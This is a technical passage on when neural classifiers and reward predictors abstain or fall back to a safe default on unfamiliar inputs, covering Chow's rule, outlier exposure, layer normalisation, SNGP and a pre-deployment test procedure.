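$$p - c(1 - p) = (1 + c)\,p - c$$

This is below 0 when $p < c/(1+c)$. Abstaining is the default only if every class meets this condition. The table gives the limit for several error costs, followed by the OCS when all classes are equally common.

| Error cost $c$ | Limit on class frequency | OCS, 2 classes | OCS, 10 classes | OCS, 100 classes |
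|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.25 | −0.35 | −0.485 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.98 |
| 4 | 0.80 | −1.5 | −3.5 | −3.95 |
| 19 | 0.95 | −9 | −17 | −18.8 |

With many equally common classes, a small penalty is enough. For ten classes, $c$ only has to exceed 1/9. For two, the penalty for a wrong answer has to exceed the reward for a right one. The safe default is therefore easy to get with a balanced dataset like CIFAR-10, but it may not be with less balanced data.

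If one class makes up 85% of the data and $c = 4$, its OCS is $0.85 - 4 \times 0.15 = 0.25$, so as inputs become unreadable, the system defaults to the common class instead of abstaining. For the skin lesions that are 95% benign, the OCS for "benign" is 0.75, and abstaining becomes the default only if the penalty for a mistake exceeds 19.

This default is rational if 95% of the unreadable pictures are also benign, because answering "benign" then earns 0.75 points on average. It is unsafe because the designer usually has no reason to expect the same frequencies among unfamiliar inputs. If the unreadable pictures come from a clinic where half the lesions are malignant, the same answer loses 1.5 points on average.

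Abstaining may also carry a penalty $h$, for example because a person has to look at the picture. This lowers the limit on class frequency to $(c - h)/(1 + c)$, which is 0.7 rather than 0.8 when $c = 4$ and $h = 0.5$.

A designer can restore the safe default in several ways, all of which worsen results on familiar inputs. One is to train with a larger penalty for errors than the real one. With $c = 6$, the limit rises to 0.857 and the OCS of the 85% class becomes −0.05. But the system then abstains on familiar pictures whose best label has a probability between 0.8 and 0.857, where answering would be better than abstaining under the real penalty of 4.

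Another option is to weight the training examples so that all classes count equally. With two classes and $c = 4$, this lowers the OCS of the 85% class from 0.25 to −1.5 and raises that of the rarer class from −3.25 to −1.5, but it distorts the predictions. For example, a familiar picture with a 95% probability of belonging to the common class has odds of 19 to 1. The weighting multiplies these odds by 15/85, giving about 3.4 to 1, or 77%. The system therefore abstains, although answering would have earned 0.75 on average.

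A more targeted fix is to require more certainty only for the common class. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) proposed separate thresholds for different classes to cope with errors in the estimated probabilities, but such thresholds would help here too. If the system gives the common label only when its probability is above 0.9, it abstains when the prediction is a constant 0.85. The stricter threshold affects only pictures for which the common label is the most probable.

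The same limit on class frequency appears in at least one quite different loss. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, list several methods, including SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers, that change the architecture or loss so that a network learns to label and to abstain together. For example, a designer could give a classifier an extra output $q_0$ for abstaining and train it on

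$$L = -\log\left(q_y + \frac{q_0}{o}\right)$$

where $o$ is a number greater than 1 that sets how much credit abstaining gets. To find when "always abstain" is the OCS, start with $q_0 = 1$ and move a tiny amount of probability to a class of frequency $p$. The average loss rises if $p < 1/o$ and falls if $p > 1/o$. So abstaining is the default only if every class is rarer than $1/o$, and $o = 1.25$ gives the familiar limit of 0.8. On a familiar picture that shows a cat with probability 0.9, this loss leads the network to split its output evenly between "cat" and abstaining, so the designer still has to choose a cut-off.

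### Three policies on four datasets

Kang and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10, OfficeHome and the two BREEDS datasets, with the same payoffs of 1, −4 and 0 throughout. The shifts were the ones from their earlier experiments, namely corrupted pictures, new picture styles and new subclasses. They compared three ways of choosing an action:

- *Reward prediction* uses a network trained with squared error on the payoffs and takes the action with the highest predicted reward.
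- *Standard classification* uses a network trained with cross-entropy and takes the most probable class.
- The *oracle* also uses a cross-entropy classifier, but answers only when the highest class probability exceeds the threshold that the payoffs imply. Before applying the threshold, the researchers adjusted its probabilities by temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one number so that confidence matches accuracy better.

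They chose the oracle's temperature on the shifted test data. Neither of the other policies had access to those data.

Reward prediction and the oracle abstained more often as the shift increased, while standard classification almost never did. All three earned similar rewards on familiar inputs. Under shift, reward prediction earned more than standard classification, and the margin grew with the shift. This margin was substantial compared with the remaining gap between reward prediction and the oracle.

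Kang and colleagues write that their method is probably no better than the state of the art in selective classification. They aimed to show that a model's OCS affects its decisions on unfamiliar inputs.

Standard classification is an easy policy to beat on badly shifted data. If it always answers and is right with frequency $a$, it earns

$$a - 4(1 - a) = 5a - 4$$

A system that always answers earns an average of 0.75 per input at 95% accuracy and 0 at 80%, and loses 1.5 at 50%. Abstaining on every input would therefore do better when accuracy is below 80%. Reward prediction also remained competitive on familiar inputs, which is more informative because abstaining on all of them would have earned nothing.

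The oracle is also a classifier trained with cross-entropy. Its OCS is the list of class frequencies, as in standard classification, yet it abstained more as the shift grew. So cross-entropy doesn't prevent a cautious fallback. The problem was that standard classification always picks the most probable class, without using the payoffs. Reward prediction differs from standard classification in both its loss and its use of the payoffs, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

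### A classifier that uses the payoffs

The standard way to combine class probabilities with payoffs is much older than deep learning. Chow (1957) assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct recognitions to design an optimum character-recognition system. *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) described an optimum rule for rejecting inputs, now known as Chow's rule. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits the 1970 paper with the cost-based formulation.

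Giving a label with probability $p$ has an expected payoff of $(1+c)p - c$. The system should give its most probable label if that payoff is above 0, which happens when $p > c/(1+c)$, and abstain otherwise. With $c = 4$, it should answer only when $p$ is above 0.8.

Papers often set the cost of an error to 1, the cost of a right answer to 0, and the cost of rejecting to some $d$. The conversion is $d = 1/(1+c)$, so the CIFAR-10 task has $d = 0.2$. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) also uses 0.2 as its example, and points out that the exact probability doesn't matter once it is known to be above 0.8, since 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. A method can therefore learn the decision without estimating the probabilities accurately everywhere.

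Reward prediction on this task is Chow's rule on a different scale. The target for each class is 1 if the class is correct and −4 if not, which is five times the usual 0-or-1 label, minus 4. A predicted reward of $v$ therefore corresponds to a probability of $(v + 4)/5$, and a reward above 0 corresponds to a probability above 0.8. The designer can change the penalty for a mistake after training by moving the reward threshold. For example, a threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of 0.9, which is the break-even point if the penalty is 9.

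So how would a classifier with Chow's rule compare with reward prediction as inputs become less familiar? Suppose that each network starts with a perfect prediction for a clear picture, and that the shift mixes this prediction linearly with the OCS, which gets a weight of $w$. The predicted reward of the correct class is

$$(1-w) \times 1 + w \times (-3.5) = 1 - 4.5w$$

which reaches 0 at $w = 1/4.5$, or about 0.22. The classifier's probability for the same class is

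$$(1-w) \times 1 + w \times 0.1 = 1 - 0.9w$$

which reaches 0.8 at $w = 0.2/0.9$. That is also $1/4.5$, so both systems start to abstain at the same point. For a class of frequency $p$ and any error cost, the switch comes at

$$w = \frac{1}{(1+c)(1-p)}$$

for both.

Both systems also have the problem with common classes. For example, two classes might have frequencies of 85% and 15%, and a clear picture from the rarer class might gradually become unreadable. With $c = 4$, both systems give the right label until $w$ is about 0.24, abstain until about 0.94, and then answer with the common class. A designer who tested only moderately degraded pictures would wrongly conclude that the fallback worked.

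The assumption of linear mixing is probably wrong for the classifier, because the signal fades before the softmax. With ten equal classes and a signal of 5 on the logit of the correct class, the classifier gives that class a probability of 0.94 on a clear picture, and this drops to 0.8 once 28% of the signal is lost. If training has raised the signal to 10, the probability on a clear picture is 0.9996, and the classifier keeps answering until 64% of the signal is lost. A reward predictor whose last-layer signal fades in the same way would switch to the safe output after losing 22%.

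On this calculation, an overconfident classifier would take longer to switch to the safe output as inputs become less familiar, which would give reward prediction a real advantage. But the designer may be able to remove most of that advantage easily with temperature scaling. A temperature of 2 reduces a signal of 10 to 5, and the designer can choose the temperature using held-out data from the *training* distribution, without seeing any unfamiliar inputs.

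The experiment by Kang and colleagues therefore lacks an important comparison with a classifier that answers only when its confidence exceeds 0.8 and was not calibrated on OOD data. If this classifier did as well as reward prediction, the benefit would come from using the payoffs, and a designer could keep an ordinary classifier. If it answered too often under shift and lost points, the choice of loss would itself matter.

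Other work only partly indicates how that arm would have performed. Rabanser and Papernot cite a large study that found a threshold on the highest softmax probability often hard to beat. In their own tests on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, temperature scaling consistently brought confidence closer to accuracy but hardly improved how well the system ranked correct predictions ahead of wrong ones when accepting inputs. Averaging the predictions of five independently trained networks improved this ranking the most.

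So the oracle's access to the shifted data probably affected how often it abstained much more than which pictures it abstained on. Kang and colleagues describe the oracle as an upper bound on the achievable reward, but a method that ranked the pictures better could earn more.

Rabanser and Papernot also tested thresholds on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures. They compared each classifier with a perfect ordering, which would accept all the classifier's correct predictions before any wrong ones. The classifiers fell further short of this ordering as the corruption became more severe, which suggests that a fixed threshold of 0.8 would let through more mistakes on badly degraded pictures. However, the study didn't include a reward predictor, which might have fallen just as far short. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) describes selective classification under covariate shift as underexplored compared with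 semantic shift, so few other studies could show whether a reward predictor does better.

Chow's rule is optimal only if the true probabilities are known exactly, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. This older objection is correct, but it is no reason to prefer reward prediction here, because predicted rewards are rescaled estimates of the same probabilities.

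The closest recent comparison comes from language models. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares TruthRL, which trains a model to abstain using rewards of 1, 0 and −1, with confidence thresholds on the same model before this training. The researchers set each threshold so that both systems answered the same number of questions. Of the questions TruthRL declined, the original model would have got 84.3% wrong, averaged over nine combinations of model and dataset. The figure was 59.5% for a threshold on answer probability and 84.6% for one on semantic entropy, which measures how much the meanings of several sampled answers differ.

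TruthRL still had a lower average error rate, mainly because the training had also improved its answers. Factual questions are very different from corrupted photographs, so this result can't replace the missing experimental arm. But it does show that a comparison with a weak threshold, or with none, can easily exaggerate the benefit of training a model to abstain.

### When predicting rewards has an advantage

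If the payoffs are known and the same for every input, a classifier with a threshold is a strong alternative to reward prediction. Reward prediction is more useful when the designer knows less about the payoffs, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* describes as the usual situation in practice.

Payoffs may vary from one input to the next. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), for example, describes a formulation in which the cost of rejecting depends on the input. A classifier still works if the system can look up the costs before it acts, because the threshold can vary with them. The threshold should be 0.5 when a mistake costs 1 and 0.9 when it costs 9.

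A classifier with a threshold does worse than a reward predictor if the penalties for mistakes are known only afterwards. For example, an app might label photographs of mushrooms as edible or not, with an average penalty of 4 for a mistake. For one kind of mushroom, "edible" is right 95% of the time, but the other 5% are a poisonous lookalike, and each mistake has a penalty of 50. A classifier with a threshold of 0.8 would answer "edible". The true expected payoff is $0.95 - 0.05 \times 50 = -1.55$, and a reward predictor trained on the actual outcomes could learn this and abstain.

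Reward prediction also works when nobody records the right answer. A company might have a log that contains each input, the action someone took and the reward that followed, without the reward that any other action would have earned. Cross-entropy needs a correct label for every example, so it isn't directly applicable. Kang and colleagues write their squared-error loss for this kind of data, with one action $a_i$ and one reward $r_i$ per example. The OCS for an action $a$ is then its average reward on the occasions when someone took it:

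$$f^{*}_{a} = \frac{\sum_i r_i\,\mathbf{1}[a_i = a]}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[a_i = a]}$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[a_i = a]$ is 1 if the action in example $i$ was $a$, and 0 otherwise.

This average depends on who chose the actions in the log, so a log of good decisions can produce a worse fallback than a log of random ones. The figure of −3.5 assumes that every label appears with every kind of picture, which is easy to arrange for CIFAR-10 because the true class determines the reward for all eleven actions. Suppose instead that the log comes from an expert who was right 95% of the time when choosing each label. "Cat" then has an average reward of $0.95 - 4 \times 0.05 = 0.75$, as does every other class, and the OCS is to answer rather than abstain. The limit is again 0.8, but it now applies to the expert's accuracy instead of the class frequencies.

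The designer should therefore compute the OCS from the log itself, rather than from the list of payoffs. If it favours answering, one remedy is to have the system take some actions at random while it collects data. Training can then weight each example by one divided by the probability of the action taken, which makes the average for each action representative of all inputs. Weighting alone won't help if the expert never called a truck a cat, because the log has no examples of the penalty for that mistake. Random actions also lose points during data collection, an average of 3.5 for each random label in the ten-class task.

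## Which networks fall back by themselves, and how to make others do so

Some networks' outputs grow instead of reverting as inputs move away from the training data, so a classifier becomes more certain and a regression network predicts ever larger numbers. The simplest example is a *multilayer perceptron* (MLP), a network of fully connected layers, with ReLU units. The graph of a ReLU is a straight line with one bend, so along any line out from the origin, the network's output is made of straight pieces, the last of which continues indefinitely.

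Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that a network's output becomes nearly straight almost as soon as inputs leave the training range. They trained MLPs on curved functions and fitted straight lines to the predictions outside that range. The lines always explained more than 99% of the variation. They also proved that, for a very wide two-layer network trained with squared error, the difference between the slope at distance $t$ from the origin and its final value shrinks like $1/t$.

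Suppose a classifier has two classes, and the gap between their logits is $0.5 + 0.2t$ at distance $t$. The probability of the leading class is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(0.5 + 0.2t)}}$$

which is 0.62 at the origin, 0.92 at $t = 10$ and above 0.9999 at $t = 50$. With an error cost of 4, and so a threshold of 0.8, the system abstains near the origin and answers everywhere beyond $t \approx 4.4$, however far the input is from anything in the training data. Temperature scaling only delays this. A temperature of 2 halves the gap and moves the switch to $t \approx 11.4$.

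Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that confidence approaches 1 as an input is scaled up in almost any direction, unless two classes have logits with identical slopes. They also multiplied images of random noise by a growing factor until the classifier was 99.9% confident. The median factor needed was 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers.

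### Scaling an input up and corrupting it

These results are compatible with the drift that Kang and colleagues measured, because scaling up an input affects the features differently from corrupting it. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling the input doubles the logits and the features at every layer. The features keep their direction, so they still line up with the strong directions of the weight matrices. In a network with biases, the signal from the input grows relative to the biases. Noise or a new picture style changes the direction of the features, and the weight matrices can then shrink the features until the biases dominate.

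The number of input dimensions matters for the same reason. If a network's input is a single number, a new input can only be larger or smaller, not in a new direction. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers. A random vector of that size has, on average, only about 0.3% of its squared length within any given ten directions, so it can easily lie almost entirely outside the directions the network uses. Unfamiliar photographs share much more with the training pictures than random vectors do, so more of their length lies within those directions.

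Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, also discuss the two findings and conclude that both are correct in their own settings. They argue that the claim that networks diverge applies only to regression networks with unbounded outputs and no normalisation layers, partly because softmax probabilities cannot diverge. That is true, but a probability can still approach 1, so a bounded output doesn't make a classifier cautious. Clipping the predictions of a network that estimates points doesn't make it cautious either. If the predicted reward for "truck" grows to 40, clipping it to the maximum of 1 still leaves it above the 0 for abstaining.

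Ordinary classifiers can remain overconfident even when pixel values are kept within the valid range. When Hein and colleagues clipped every pixel in their scaled-up noise images to that range, the classifiers were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images. At the median scaling factor for CIFAR-10, only about an eighth of the pixel values stay below the maximum after clipping, so the picture is mostly white with scattered specks. No adversary had to design it pixel by pixel. A designer who expects overexposed photographs shouldn't assume that a classifier will fall back to a safe output when it sees them.

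A network's output may level off far from the optimal constant solution (OCS). Rocha and colleagues trained small networks on $x^2$ for $x$ between −3 and 3, so the labels ran from 0 to 9. With evenly spaced training inputs, the OCS for squared error is 3. A network with sigmoid units, which flatten out for large positive and negative inputs, levelled off at about 20 on one side of the training range and 23 on the other. Both values are farther from the OCS than any training label.

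In 14 of 15 runs with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in transformers, the network's output diverged in both directions. A single GELU unit grows in one direction and goes to zero in the other, but a trained network usually contains units facing both ways, so some units grow on each side. In the remaining run, all the units faced the same way, and the output returned to the output bias on one side.

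Rocha and colleagues warn that when a network does revert, its plausible constant output arouses less suspicion than a visibly diverging value. Someone would notice an estimated age of 4,000, but probably not the average age that a network trained with squared error gives for a blurred face. This doesn't make diverging networks preferable, because a diverging classifier reports high confidence, which also looks normal.

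### What layer normalisation guarantees

Layer normalisation takes a layer's features for a single input, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. The resulting feature vector has the same length however large the input was. If the rest of the network depends on the input only through these features, then for any fixed set of weights its output can't grow without limit. The limit depends on the weights, so the outputs could still be large after training.

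Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, derived a limit that depends on the training data. Their tool is the *neural tangent kernel*, $\Theta(x, x')$, which measures how much a small training step on an example $x'$ changes the network's output at $x$. In an infinitely wide network, this kernel stays the same throughout training. With squared error, the prediction of the fully trained network, averaged over random starting weights, is then

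$$E[f(x)] = k^\top K^{-1} y$$

Here $k$ lists the kernel values between $x$ and each of the $n$ training inputs, the matrix $K$ contains the values between all pairs of training inputs, and $y$ lists the labels.

Without layer normalisation, the entries of $k$ can grow without limit as $x$ gets larger. Ziomek and colleagues proved that if such a network uses ReLUs or similar units, there is a training set for which its average prediction also grows without limit. They also proved that if a fully connected network has at least one layer normalisation anywhere in it, then $\Theta(x, x) \le C$ for every input $x$, where $C$ is a constant.

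The limit on predictions follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the inner product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths. Applied to the kernel, it gives

$$|\Theta(x, x')| \le \sqrt{\Theta(x,x)\,\Theta(x',x')} \le C$$

so $k$ has $n$ entries of size at most $C$, and its length is at most $\sqrt{n}\,C$. The length of $y$ is at most $\sqrt{n}\max|y|$. Multiplying by $K^{-1}$ stretches a vector by a factor of at most $1/\lambda_{\min}$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $K$. Together these give

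$$|E[f(x)]| \le \frac{n\,C \max|y|}{\lambda_{\min}}$$

The published formula takes the square root of $C \max|y| / \lambda_{\min}$, which can't be right. Multiplying all the labels by 100 also multiplies the prediction by 100, but the published limit grows only tenfold.

The limit can be far too high to be useful. For an age estimator trained on 1,000 faces, with labels up to 100, $C = 1$ and $\lambda_{\min} = 0.01$, it guarantees only that the average prediction is at most 10 million years. Ziomek and colleagues note that they derived the limit for the worst case and that it may not be tight for typical data.

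The same formula for the prediction also shows how reversion and divergence can come from one mechanism. Suppose an unfamiliar input has the same kernel value $b$ with every training example, and each training example has the same average kernel value $m$ with the training set as a whole. The formula then simplifies to

$$E[f(x)] = \frac{b}{m}\,\bar{y}$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the mean label. If $b = m$, the network predicts the mean, which is the OCS. With a mean age of 40, it predicts 20 if $b$ is half of $m$, and 200 if $b$ is five times $m$. Scaling up an input can raise $b$ indefinitely in a network without layer normalisation. Layer normalisation stops this growth, but it doesn't make $b$ equal to $m$.

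Ziomek and colleagues tested ordinary, finite networks on two real problems. In one, they trained networks with two hidden layers to predict a measure of structural difference for proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms, then tested them on larger proteins. The table gives the coefficient of determination, $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the mean of the test labels.

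| Model | $R^2$, smaller proteins | $R^2$, larger proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation before both hidden layers | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Before the first only | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Before the second only | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| No layer normalisation | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| XGBoost | 0.61 | 0.27 |

XGBoost adds up the outputs of many decision trees. Each tree gives a constant output beyond its last split, so XGBoost's predictions are also bounded, but they were no better than those of the network without layer normalisation. A bounded output therefore can't fully explain the improvement.

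For the other problem, the networks learned to estimate age from faces labelled White, Black, Asian or Indian, and the test used faces from the dataset's remaining category, "Others". With layer normalisation before the first hidden layer, $R^2$ was 0.68 on the familiar groups and 0.47 on the new one. With layer normalisation before both hidden layers, the scores were 0.66 and 0.42. The network without layer normalisation did about as well on the familiar groups but clearly worse on the new one.

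Neither experiment measured how close the predictions came to the OCS. An $R^2$ of 0.5 means the predictions still followed the input quite well, whereas a network that had fully reverted would score 0 or less. Stable extrapolation and a safe fallback are different goals. In the ten-class task, a network with layer normalisation could predict 0.5 points for "truck" on every unreadable picture, so its output would be stable but the system would never abstain.

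### Training on outliers

A designer who can't rely on a network to revert can train it to do so, by adding unfamiliar inputs to the training data with the safe default as their target. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, do this for classifiers. They take a large, varied collection of outliers that contains none of the test data, and minimise

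$$E_{\text{in}}\left[-\log q_y(x)\right] + \lambda\, E_{\text{out}}\left[-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \log q_j(x')\right]$$

where $M$ is the number of classes. The first term is the usual cross-entropy. The other is lowest when the classifier gives every class a probability of $1/M$ on the outliers, and $\lambda$ sets how much this counts.

Outlier exposure made both image and text classifiers much better at separating familiar from unfamiliar inputs. With the threshold set to catch 95% of unfamiliar pictures, it reduced the share of familiar pictures wrongly flagged from 34.9% to 9.5% for a CIFAR-10 classifier, and from 66.3% to 14.0% for Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The unfamiliar test pictures came from sources that the classifiers had not seen in training, so the improvement extended beyond the outliers used to train them.

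Outlier exposure also lets a designer choose a default other than the OCS. When classes are imbalanced, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using the class frequencies as the target on outliers instead of equal probabilities. This would be a mistake for the skin lesions, 95% of which are benign, because with a penalty of 4 for errors the system would answer "benign" on every outlier. Equal probabilities of 50% would make it abstain. If the network predicts points and the outliers belong to none of its classes, the target could be −4 for every label and 0 for abstaining.

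The choice of outliers matters a great deal. Hein and colleagues used only smoothed random noise as outliers. They trained one network to give equal probabilities to all classes on the noise, and another to do so even after an optimiser had altered the noise to raise the network's confidence. The table shows the average highest class probability for their CIFAR-10 classifiers.

| Test pictures | Ordinary training | Trained on noise | Trained on altered noise |
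|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (familiar) | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 (new classes) | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Smoothed noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |

The ordinary classifier's average confidence on noise was 0.825, lower than on familiar pictures but above the 0.8 needed to answer when $c = 4$. The classifier had started to revert, but not far enough to change many decisions. Training on noise fixed this completely for noise of the same kind, but had no effect on photographs from the new classes. It didn't increase the error rate on familiar pictures, which was 8.87% both for the ordinary network and after training on noise, and 8.44% after training on altered noise.

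Training on altered noise also can't remove the underlying problem with scaling. The network trained this way still reached 99.9% confidence when the experimenters multiplied noise images by a large enough factor. The median factor needed rose from 8.1 to 45.3 for CIFAR-10 but stayed at 9.9 for CIFAR-100.

Real photographs work better as outliers. In a later comparison in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (Meinke and Hein, 2019), outlier exposure raised the AUROC from 0.873 to 0.953 for separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100. Its outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web. CIFAR-100 comes from the same collection, so the training outliers probably resembled the test outliers more than they would in practice, even though Hendrycks and colleagues removed the CIFAR pictures themselves.

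All these results are for small image classifiers and simple text networks from 2018 and 2019. Outlier exposure is still easy to apply to a small model with a narrow task, since almost any other data can serve as outliers. Unfamiliar examples are harder to find for a model pretrained on much of the web, and choosing familiar ones by mistake would teach it to abstain on things it knows.

### Classifiers with a guaranteed uniform output

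Outlier exposure gives no guarantee for inputs that the outliers don't resemble. Meinke and Hein get one by changing how the classifier computes its probabilities. Alongside the network, they fit two density models, $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ for the training data and $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ for a collection of outliers. The final probability of class $y$ is

$$\hat{p}(y \mid x) = \frac{q_y(x)\,p_{\text{in}}(x) + \frac{\lambda}{M}\,p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x) + \lambda\,p_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

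where $q_y(x)$ is the network's own probability and $\lambda$, which they set to 1, is the assumed ratio of outliers to familiar inputs.

This is a weighted average of the network's prediction and equal probabilities. Suppose a ten-class network gives "cat" a probability of 0.99. If the picture is 100 times more likely under the familiar density than under the outlier density, the final probability of "cat" is 0.98. It drops to 0.545 if the densities are equal, and to 0.11 if the outlier density is 100 times higher. The top class never changes, so the system also needs a rule that uses the payoffs to decide when to abstain. If the penalty for an error is 4 and the network gives its label a probability of 1, the system abstains when the outlier density exceeds 2/7 of the familiar density.

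Both densities are mixtures of Gaussians, and the guarantee holds because training forces every Gaussian for the outliers to be wider than every Gaussian for the familiar data. A wide Gaussian fades more slowly, so far from the training data the outlier density must be much larger than the density for familiar data, whatever the network predicts. For any chosen $\epsilon > 0$, the theorem gives an explicit distance beyond which no class can have a probability above $(1+\epsilon)/M$.

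To test their method, Meinke and Hein took 200 images of random noise and computed a region around each in which the method guarantees a probability of at most 1.1 times $1/M$. They then searched these regions for images on which other classifiers were more confident than on a typical familiar picture. Against a classifier trained with outlier exposure, the search succeeded for all 200 images on all five datasets. It never succeeded against their own method, as the theorem guarantees.

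However, the theorem uses the pixel distance between two images, after rescaling each direction by how much the training images vary along it. A photograph of an unfamiliar animal can be close to the training data by this measure. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, where the guarantee doesn't help, the AUROC was 0.942, slightly lower than with outlier exposure.

Meinke and Hein describe their method as costing no test accuracy, and Hendrycks and colleagues chose $\lambda$ so that the effect of outlier exposure on accuracy was negligible. The error rates that Meinke and Hein measured on familiar pictures only partly agree:

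| Dataset | Ordinary classifier | Outlier exposure | Guaranteed-uniform classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| FashionMNIST | 4.8% | 5.7% | 4.9% |
| SVHN | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.6% | 4.7% | 5.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.3% | 24.7% | 25.9% |

The guarantee barely raised error on four datasets, but on CIFAR-100 it added 2.6 percentage points. Outlier exposure lowered error on CIFAR-10 and noticeably raised it on SVHN. The networks were a LeNet and ResNet18s, so a designer should measure the effect again on a current model. The formula applies to any classifier, but the density models may be the obstacle. A mixture of 100 Gaussians is a crude description of large photographs, and text has no pixels to measure distances between.

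### Output layers that return to a prior

The choice of output layer can also make a network fall back to a default. In a *radial basis function* network, each logit is a weighted sum of terms $e^{-\gamma r^2}$, where $r$ is the distance from the input to a training example. These terms approach zero far from the data, so the logits, and therefore the class probabilities, become nearly equal. Hein and colleagues calculated how far from the data an input must be for this to happen. With ten classes, $\gamma = 1$ and weights that differ between any two classes by at most 10 in total, every probability is within 0.01 of 10% once the nearest training example is more than about 2.2 units away.

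Such networks work poorly on raw photographs, because the distance between two images' pixel values barely reflects how much their content differs. *SNGP* (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process) therefore applies the idea to the features of a deep network. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) introduced SNGP, which makes two changes to an ordinary classifier. It replaces the output layer with a Gaussian process, which returns to a preset prior away from the training data, and it uses spectral normalisation to limit how much each hidden layer can stretch its input.

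The limit on stretching keeps different inputs apart. In a ResNet, each block adds a correction $g(h)$ to its input $h$. If $g$ can stretch distances by a factor of at most $a$, with $a < 1$, then the distance between any two inputs after the block is between $1 - a$ and $1 + a$ times the distance before it. An unfamiliar input therefore can't end up with exactly the same features as a familiar one. Without this limit, the two might overlap, as the dogs and cats did in Li and colleagues' experiment. Even with it, the features may preserve pixel distances between inputs without capturing which differences matter.

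After each training step, SNGP applies spectral normalisation and updates a matrix that it uses to compute the variance of the logits. Prediction needs only one pass through the network and a small extra calculation. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) explains that the final probability depends on both the size of the logit, which reflects distance from the decision boundary, and the variance, which reflects distance from the training data. A standard approximation for two classes divides the logit by $\sqrt{1 + \pi v / 8}$, where $v$ is the variance. A logit of 4 gives a probability of 0.98 when the variance is zero and 0.79 when it is 20. If the penalty for an error were 4, the system would abstain in the second case.

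The designer has to check the prior as carefully as the OCS. A prior mean of zero for every logit gives equal probabilities, which is a cautious default for a classifier that uses the payoffs. For a network that predicts points, a prior mean of zero would make every label look as good as abstaining. Subtracting the OCS from the targets before training and adding it back to the predictions would make the network fall back to −3.5 for each label. Limiting the weights may also reduce accuracy on familiar inputs, which the designer should measure with and without the limit.

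Distance from the training data may not be the right trigger for falling back. *Into the Danger Zone* (Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang, 2026) proves that for certain very smooth functions of many variables, suitable networks trained on enough data remain accurate well outside the training range. Falling back to a safe output for those inputs would discard good predictions.

Rocha and colleagues make a similar objection. In their example, the training data determine the answer to 56.3% of distant queries for a model that has found the exact rule. Distance-based uncertainty measures gave these queries the highest scores. But the ordinary networks in the same example answered them confidently and wrongly, so abstaining was the right decision for a network that hadn't found the rule.

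### A check before deployment

Designers can't tell from good accuracy on held-out familiar data whether a network will fall back to a safe output. In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) trained two identical networks on $\sin x$ between $-\pi$ and $\pi$. One received $x$ and the other received $\sin x$ and $\cos x$. Both had a relative error of 0.3% in this range. Between $\pi$ and $3\pi$, the error was still 0.3% for the network given $\sin x$ and $\cos x$, but 156% for the one given $x$, whose output gradually levelled off.

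They also proved that more careful testing within the training range may not help. Suppose two functions have a root-mean-square difference of 0.01 in that range, and a designer has 100 measurements from it, with noise of standard deviation 0.2. Any method of telling the functions apart will be right at most 60% of the time for at least one of them, even if they diverge completely outside the range. Measurements from just beyond the edge of the range can distinguish them.

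The designer therefore has to test the network on inputs outside the training distribution, at several strengths:

1. Start from the OCS already checked at the design stage. If outlier training or a prior sets a different default, use that default in its place.
2. List the shifts the system may meet, such as noise, blur, overexposure and new classes, and prepare test inputs from mild to extreme for each.
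3. Record the distance between each prediction and the OCS, the action the system takes, and its payoff if the right answer is known.
4. Plot the distance and the share of inputs on which the system abstains against the strength of the shift.
5. Reject the design if the distance rises as the shift gets stronger, or if the system still answers when the inputs are unreadable.

The two-class example from the start of this section fails both tests. With equally common classes, its OCS assigns each class a probability of 50%, and the distance is the KL divergence from those probabilities.

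| Distance $t$ from the origin | Probability of leading class | Distance to the OCS | Action when $c = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.03 | Abstain |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.22 | Answer |
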